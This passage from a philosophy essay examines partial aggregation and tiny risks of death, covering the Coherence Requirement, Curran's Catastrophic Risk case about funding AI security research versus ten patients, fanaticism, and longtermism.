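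The theory also needs a way to decide whose claims to compare. In Death by Designation, a villain's virus has infected everyone in a large city. Superman will die of it, and everyone else will suffer a substantial harm that is just too small to count against certain death. The rescuer knows all the inhabitants by their legal names, and knows that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, with equal probability. The rescuer can cure either Superman or everyone else.

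Suppose the substantial harm is 0.09. If the rescuer lists people by legal name, Kent and Wayne each have a claim of about 0.5, so the bar is about 0.05. The other inhabitants' claims then count, and in a large city together they outweigh Kent's and Wayne's. If the rescuer lists "Superman" instead, his claim is 1 and the bar is 0.1, so the other inhabitants' claims don't count. The city is the same in both cases, so the two verdicts cannot both be right.

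Steuwer describes a method that would settle this, although he built it for the ex post view, which he rejects. In each possible outcome, we rank people by how much they lose. We treat "the person who loses most", "the person who loses second most" and so on as the claimants, and discount each claim by the chance that whoever holds that rank is unharmed. Suppose each of forty million Californians has a gun pointed at them, and each gun has an independent one in forty million chance of firing. The worst-off Californian then has a 63 per cent chance of dying, the second worst-off 26 per cent and the third 8 per cent. In Death by Designation, this method favours Superman. But in Fair Lottery, "the person who loses most" has a 99 per cent chance of dying under this method, which restores the strong claim of "someone" that Francis had argued against.

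Francis responds with the Coherence Requirement. A way of listing people is admissible only if it lists each person who thinks they are at risk exactly once and gives each a claim that matches their own assessment of that risk. No entrant in Fair Lottery thinks they have a 99 per cent chance of dying, so ranking is inadmissible there. Any two admissible lists must produce the same claims. The justification is that respect for separate persons means looking at the situation through each person's eyes, as Voorhoeve puts it, and before the draw no one has the perspective of "the person who loses most".

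The Coherence Requirement works only when the rescuer and everyone affected have the same information. Superman knows who he is, so the requirement does not settle Death by Designation, and Francis has no general solution. Even when everyone has the same information, following the requirement can mean overlooking a conflict of interests. Steuwer imagines a doctor with two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. The doctor doesn't know who has which disease and must give both patients the same treatment. If she identifies them by name, each has an even chance of having either disease, so their interests look identical. If she identifies them by disease, one will gain at the other's expense, and Steuwer thinks she should identify them this way. But if the patients were awake and knew no more than she does, the Coherence Requirement would require her to identify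 them by name.

The same problem arises with the dust cloud that will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. If nobody knows who that is, then under the requirement, every Californian counts as having the same tiny risk. Enough headaches would then outweigh the death, even though that person is certain to die.

### Headaches that might kill

Francis does not discuss harms that are almost always trivial but occasionally fatal, so the following test applies the theory's definitions to such a case. Suppose 200,000 people are each about to have a headache of size 0.00001, and each headache carries a one in a billion risk of death. The rescuer can either prevent all the headaches and the risks they carry, or save one person who will otherwise certainly die.

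The worst that can happen to each of the 200,000 is death, so each claim has a relevance-retaining strength of 1 and counts against the dying person's. Each claim adds its whole expected loss, 0.00001 for the headache and 0.000000001 for the risk of death. These losses total 2.0002, of which the risk of death contributes 0.0002. The rescuer should therefore prevent the headaches and let the person die. If the headaches carried no risk of death, none of the 200,000 claims would count.

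Lowering the risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total, because relevance-retaining strength does not depend on probability. Headaches that carry no risk of death may also be rare. Lazar notes that ordinary painkillers have rare side effects that could make a driver lose control of a car. If preventing a headache nearly always removes some minute risk of death, the theory lets headaches outweigh a known person's life in nearly every real case, which Partial Aggregation was meant to rule out. This problem affects the full theory but not Small Risks Are Relevant, which requires only that the risks of death count.

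Steuwer has an objection that does apply to the thesis. Kamm holds that if we can save either of two people, we should not choose one of them merely because we could then also cure somebody's sore throat. Suppose instead that saving one of them means calling an ambulance, which imposes a tiny risk of death on others. If tiny risks of death stay relevant, we are required to save the other person. On the invented scale, a sore throat as bad as a headache would be ten thousand times worse in expectation than a one-in-a-billion risk of death, yet only the risk would determine whom we save.

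Judging each part of a claim separately would fix the headache case. The parts would have to be a person's possible outcomes, not single pains, because otherwise someone facing decades of daily headaches would have no claim. For each of the 200,000 people, the outcome with only a headache falls below the bar and is excluded, but the outcome in which they die still counts. The total is then 0.0002, and the rescuer saves the dying person. The verdicts on New York and the lotteries do not change.

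But separate judgement can give a person a claim that goes against their own interests. Suppose the 200,000 already have their headaches, and the rescuer could give them a drug that cures a headache but has a one in a billion chance of killing the person who takes it. On balance, each of them would be better off with the drug. If the dying person's claim excludes the headaches, only the risk still counts, so each of the 200,000 has a claim against a drug they would choose to take. Francis prefers ex ante claims partly because they reflect how each person would weigh the risks and benefits overall. A further rule could discard any part of a claim that goes against what is best for its holder on balance, but that rule would need its own justification.

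## Ten patients or research against an AI catastrophe

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, the philosopher Emma Curran (2025) describes a case called Catastrophic Risk. It has the same structure as the choice between New York and Texas, but is more realistic, and a donor might recognise it. A philanthropist named Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who have tried everything else and will certainly die without the treatment. If they get it, they will almost certainly all survive. Or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million chance of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill them all, and his donation would cut that chance to five in ten million. The expected number of deaths would fall from 100 to 50, so the research would save 50 lives in expectation, compared with about ten for the treatment.

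Curran argues that anyone who doubts that harms always add up should choose the patients. She is arguing against longtermism, the view that in many important decisions we should do whatever is best for the far future. Longtermists usually defend this view by multiplying a very small chance of helping each future person by an enormous number of people. Curran thinks these chances will nearly always be small, even when the danger is large, because we have little control over the far future.

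On the ex ante half of her argument, the research lowers each citizen's risk of death by five in ten million, which gives each of them a claim of 0.0000005 on the invented scale. With the bar at one tenth, that claim is 200,000 times too weak to count against a patient's claim.

The ex post half depends on whether the citizens would die together. If each had a separate one in a million risk, about 100 of them would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could then appeal to the people he expected to save, whoever they turned out to be, and Curran accepts that an ex post theorist could fund the research. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. That leaves 100 million claims against death, and Curran discounts each one by the improbability that the donation makes a difference. Each claim is then back to 0.0000005, so the patients again take priority.

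This matters to Curran because it changes what Arthur can say to the patients. With separate risks, he can tell them that saving them would have meant about 50 other deaths. With a shared risk, he is almost certain that saving them would have led to no other deaths. Curran holds that expected numbers have no moral importance of their own and matter only when they track what we can reasonably expect to happen.

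Curran acknowledges in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that the same reasoning counts against ordinary disaster planning. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and the money to protect them could instead cure one dying patient. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet on both standard views, the money should go to the patient. Curran agrees that governments seem obliged to deal with such volcanoes. She suggests that they can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention, because some disaster will probably happen eventually and the programme will then save lives. This justification is much weaker for a catastrophe that will probably never happen.

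### Fifty against ten

Under Francis's proposal, Arthur should fund the research. Death is the worst that could happen to each citizen if Arthur treats the patients, so all 100 million claims count. These claims add up to 50, compared with about ten for the patients' claims.

Whether the citizens would die together makes no difference, because the strength of each person's claim depends only on that person's own prospects. A citizen whose risk falls by five in ten million gains the same amount whether or not the neighbours share the risk. The comparison also favours the city under the volcano, by 5,000 to one, without any appeal to a wider programme.

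Curran has two general reasons for refusing to add up such small claims. The first is that considering tiny risks to other people seems disrespectful when somebody faces a large one. Francis has the opposite intuition about the Texans, and neither intuition can refute the other. The second is that nobody experiences the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects. But nobody experiences the sum of four lost legs either, and Partial Aggregation allows four lost legs to outweigh a death.

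### Would you have to take the risk yourself?

Curran's more specific argument develops Voorhoeve's explanation of why Yolanda's headache does not count against Xavier's life. Under her Sacrifice Test, a claim against one harm is relevant to a claim against another only if a person may avoid the first harm rather than save somebody else from the second. Claims to keep one's legs pass this test, but claims against headaches do not.

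She applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a fairly dangerous road with poor visibility. Nobody else can help, and without help the child will probably suffocate. Harry sees no traffic, but if he crosses, there is a very small chance that a vehicle will appear and kill him. Most people would say he must cross. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test, just as a headache does, and on Curran's argument the citizens' claims cannot count against the patients'.

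People have told Curran that their intuitions might differ if Harry had to enter a low-risk death lottery to save the child. She is not sure hers do, and she trusts judgements about everyday risks more than those about abstract ones.

Francis's paper does not discuss the test. A defender could begin by questioning what it measures. Suppose Harry may give his own interests ten times their normal weight, and his risk is one in a million. His claim then comes to 0.00001, and the child's is close to 1. Harry's claim is so small that he has to cross even if it counts. The test may therefore measure only how much a claim adds, when the question is whether it adds anything.

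This reply is incomplete, because it works equally well for headaches. The defender needs a reason to treat a headache differently from a tiny risk of death, and larger numbers may provide one. Suppose the child will live only if ten million people each put up with a headache. Anyone who accepts Partial Aggregation should say that they must. Now suppose the child will live only if ten million people each run a separate one in a million risk of death. About ten of them would die to save one child, and it is hard to believe that they are obliged to take the risk. So the duty to accept a headache still holds when many more people have to accept one, unlike the duty to accept a small risk of death.

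Curran could answer that the example works only because the risks are separate. If the ten million shared a single risk, probably none of them would die, and it would again seem right to save the child. To extend the result to shared risks, the defender needs the Individualist Restriction, the principle that a person's claim does not depend on whether other people's fates are tied to their own. So the Sacrifice Test is a serious problem for Francis only if the Restriction is false, in which case the defender has no good answer to it.

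### A flight path over one island

Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that an ex post theorist could count the citizens' claims by changing the order of the steps. The theorist would first compare the harms at full size to decide which claims are relevant, then discount those claims for improbability. Since people on both sides face death, all their claims would count, and the theorist would favor the research.

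Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over a remote island that has one inhabitant. The route would save a great many passengers time, but it would expose the islander to a tiny risk that a plane falls on them. Surely we may open the route. But if we compare the harms before discounting them for their probability, the delays are too minor to count against a death. We could then never impose a risk of serious harm for the sake of convenience, however small the risk.

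Francis's theory avoids this result because it uses the full size of a harm only to decide whether a claim stays in the count. Suppose the islander's risk is one in a billion and a delay is a tenth as bad as a headache, or 0.000001. Whether the islander's claim excludes the delays depends on the islander's expected loss, which is only 0.000000001, so the delays count. One passenger's delay outweighs the islander's risk a thousand times over. Curran's objection works against a theory that gives each claim a single strength, measured before discounting, but not against Francis's.

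### No probability is too small

If no risk of death is too small to count, any risk can outweigh the ten patients if enough people face it. When *N* people share a probability *p* of dying, their claims total *N* × *p* and outweigh the patients' claims whenever that exceeds ten. Suppose 10²³ people share a 10⁻²⁰ risk of dying in a single catastrophe. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so on Francis's theory we should remove the risk and let the ten patients die, although removing it would almost certainly save nobody.

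Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough stake outweighs any certain, modest good, though Francis's paper never uses the word. The fanaticism here is limited to serious harms. A 10⁻²⁰ risk of a headache would still not count against a death, but no probability of a serious harm is too small to count.

We cannot plausibly avoid this result by giving very small risks less than their proportional weight. Suppose the 10²³ people enter a lottery that is certain to kill exactly 1,000 of them. Each again has a 10⁻²⁰ risk of death, and surely we should save the 1,000 rather than the ten. Under the Restriction, each person's claim is just as strong when they all live or die together. So if we discount tiny risks enough to save the ten in the first case, we must also save the ten rather than the 1,000 in the second. Francis's argument for protecting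 New York therefore leads to fanaticism when the numbers are large enough.

This removes something that had seemed attractive about Partial Aggregation. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, imagines a donor, Sarah, who can either give a million dollars in cash to about a thousand very poor households or fund AI research with a tiny chance of benefiting a vast number of future people. Many people are uneasy about betting on the tiny chance, and Heikkinen suggests that their unease may be about what we owe to individuals as well as how to handle small probabilities. That explanation works on the standard ex ante view, because the households have much stronger claims. If Francis is right, small chances of serious harm count as well, so any remaining unease needs another explanation.

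### Reckless, timid or nontransitive

Fanaticism is hard to avoid on any theory. In *Summary*, a short piece for general readers, Francis explains an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that every theory is reckless, timid or nontransitive. A reckless theory sometimes recommends almost certain disaster for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory sometimes rules out taking a slightly bigger risk, however much bigger the prize. A nontransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

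Imagine a series of tickets, each of which could save ten times as many lives as the one before but is slightly less likely to work. The expected number of lives saved grows almost tenfold each time, so each ticket seems better than the one before. If it is, and "better than" is transitive, a ticket far along the series is better than the first, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

Suppose each ticket would save a different group of people. On the standard ex ante view, each ticket is better than the one before, because the people in both groups have nearly equal claims and the later group is larger. But the first ticket is better than one far enough along, whose beneficiaries have claims too weak to count, so the standard view is nontransitive. Francis's theory is reckless here, because only deaths are at stake, so every claim counts and the theory favours saving the greatest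 expected number. Partial Aggregation can rank options in a circle when it compares deaths with lesser harms, but this doesn't help the theory avoid recklessness in a series that contains only deaths.

Reckless theories have trouble with infinite values, since they rank any chance of an infinite good above any guaranteed finite good. They also overvalue the St. Petersburg gamble, in which a coin is flipped until it lands tails and the prize, in years of life, starts at one and doubles with each head. A reckless agent who maximises expected years of life prefers this gamble to any guaranteed finite number of years, and therefore to every result the gamble could have.

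Timid theories have a stranger problem, which is that they can make what we should do here depend on what someone did in another galaxy. Suppose one option saves ten people if a die shows 1, 2 or 3, and another saves 1,010 people if it shows 1 or 2. In some case of this kind, with the probabilities closer together, a timid theory prefers the first option. But on a 1 or 2, ten people are saved either way, and a rescuer in a distant galaxy might be the one saving them. If that rescuer had not tried, we would be choosing between saving ten people on a 3 and saving 1,000 on a 1 or 2, and the second option is obviously better.

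One way to be timid is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* mentions two historical thresholds, Buffon's one in 10,000 and Condorcet's one in 144,768. Both would exclude the risks to the citizens in Catastrophic Risk but not New York's risk, which is only just above Buffon's threshold. Kosonen objects that the result depends on how finely we divide the risks. The chance that an asteroid ends humanity on one particular day in 2055 is negligible, but the chance of extinction from a pandemic this century is not. Ignoring tiny chances of making a difference can also stop a group from preventing a disaster. If an asteroid were approaching and we had many cheap defences, each with a tiny chance of working, we would launch none of them, even if launching them all would almost certainly save us.

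Francis's cases raise another difficulty. If the threshold applies to each person's risk, we must ignore a trillion deaths among the quintillion Andromedans, because each one's risk is only one in a million. If it applies to the chance that anybody dies, whether a person's claim counts depends on who else is at risk, which violates the Restriction.

### People who do not exist yet

With the world's present population, the fanatical cases are less extreme. A risk of death to each of eight billion people outweighs ten certain deaths only if it is greater than about one in 800 million. People already guard against some very small risks of death, though not ones that small. The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reports an example from the longtermists Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill: cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks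 it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt. But wearing a helmet is a small burden, whereas Arthur has to let ten people die.

Kosonen estimates that a $10,000 donation would save 2.5 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation, or, if it went to research against an AI catastrophe, would reduce the chance of extinction from AI this century by one in ten billion. For the eight billion people alive today, that reduction is worth 0.8 expected lives, so the malaria donation saves more. The estimate assumes a deliberately low 0.1 per cent risk of extinction from AI. With the 5 per cent that Kosonen gives as the median expert estimate, and the same proportional reduction, the research would save 40 expected lives, more than the malaria donation even without counting future people. On the lower estimate, the research does better only if future people have claims too.

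Francis does not settle whether future people have ordinary claims. The people in the paper's cases exist whatever the rescuer does, and the rescuer knows their names. An action that changes the far future will also change who is born, so a future person may owe their existence to the choice that seems to harm them. It is unclear what such a person's worst possible loss would be, or whether never being born is a loss at all. The Coherence Requirement matches each person's claim to their own assessment of their risk, so it gives no guidance about people who do not yet exist. Curran also sets these problems aside by assuming that future people have ordinary claims, and she argues that those claims would still be too weak.

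Heikkinen raises a further problem about extinction. Even if coming into existence benefits a person, it may be a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty. The claims of possible people could then be weak because they have less at stake, as well as because the chance of helping them is small. Francis's argument about small risks would not address the smaller stakes.

Jakob Lohmar and Bob Fischer debated the practical consequences before Francis's paper came out. Fischer had argued that contractualism, on which an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, does not favour prioritising existential risks. He used the ex ante view, to complement Curran's argument about the ex post view. Lohmar agreed about what the ex ante view implies for existential risks, but doubted that it favours global health charities either, since each of the many people they might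 help has only a small chance of benefiting. He thought the view might instead favour helping needy people we know, even if the same money would do a hundred times more good elsewhere. Fischer granted this possibility, but replied that people have weaker claims to expensive help than to cheap help, which supports inexpensive ways of saving lives.

They disagreed more deeply about whether to take the ex ante view seriously. Lohmar thought that its neglect of statistical lives came close to refuting it, and Fischer replied that every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere. Lohmar added that other, more plausible ways to limit aggregation under risk would allow work on existential risks, and mentioned that Francis's unpublished paper reached similar results. So even if Fischer is right that both versions of contractualism point away from work on existential risks, other views that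 limit aggregation may not.

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, shows that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone has unattractive consequences. He compares a guaranteed benefit to everyone alive now with a chance of at most one in 1,000 of a much better future, in which different people would be born. One of his arguments that the gamble can be better is adapted from Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose a guaranteed great future would be better than a modest improvement to the present. We can then lower the probability of the great future in small steps and make that future vastly better at each step. To deny that the gamble eventually becomes better, we have to be timid at some step or give up transitivity.

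Another of his arguments relies on the principle that, if the same people exist either way, an option is better when it is better in expectation for everyone affected. A third relies on the principle that how we compare options should not depend on things we cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Similar results hold when an action also makes the future population larger, as preventing extinction would.

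Wilkinson's results are about which prospects are better, whereas Curran and Francis disagree about what we ought to do. Curran can accept that funding the research would be better and still hold that Arthur must treat the ten patients.
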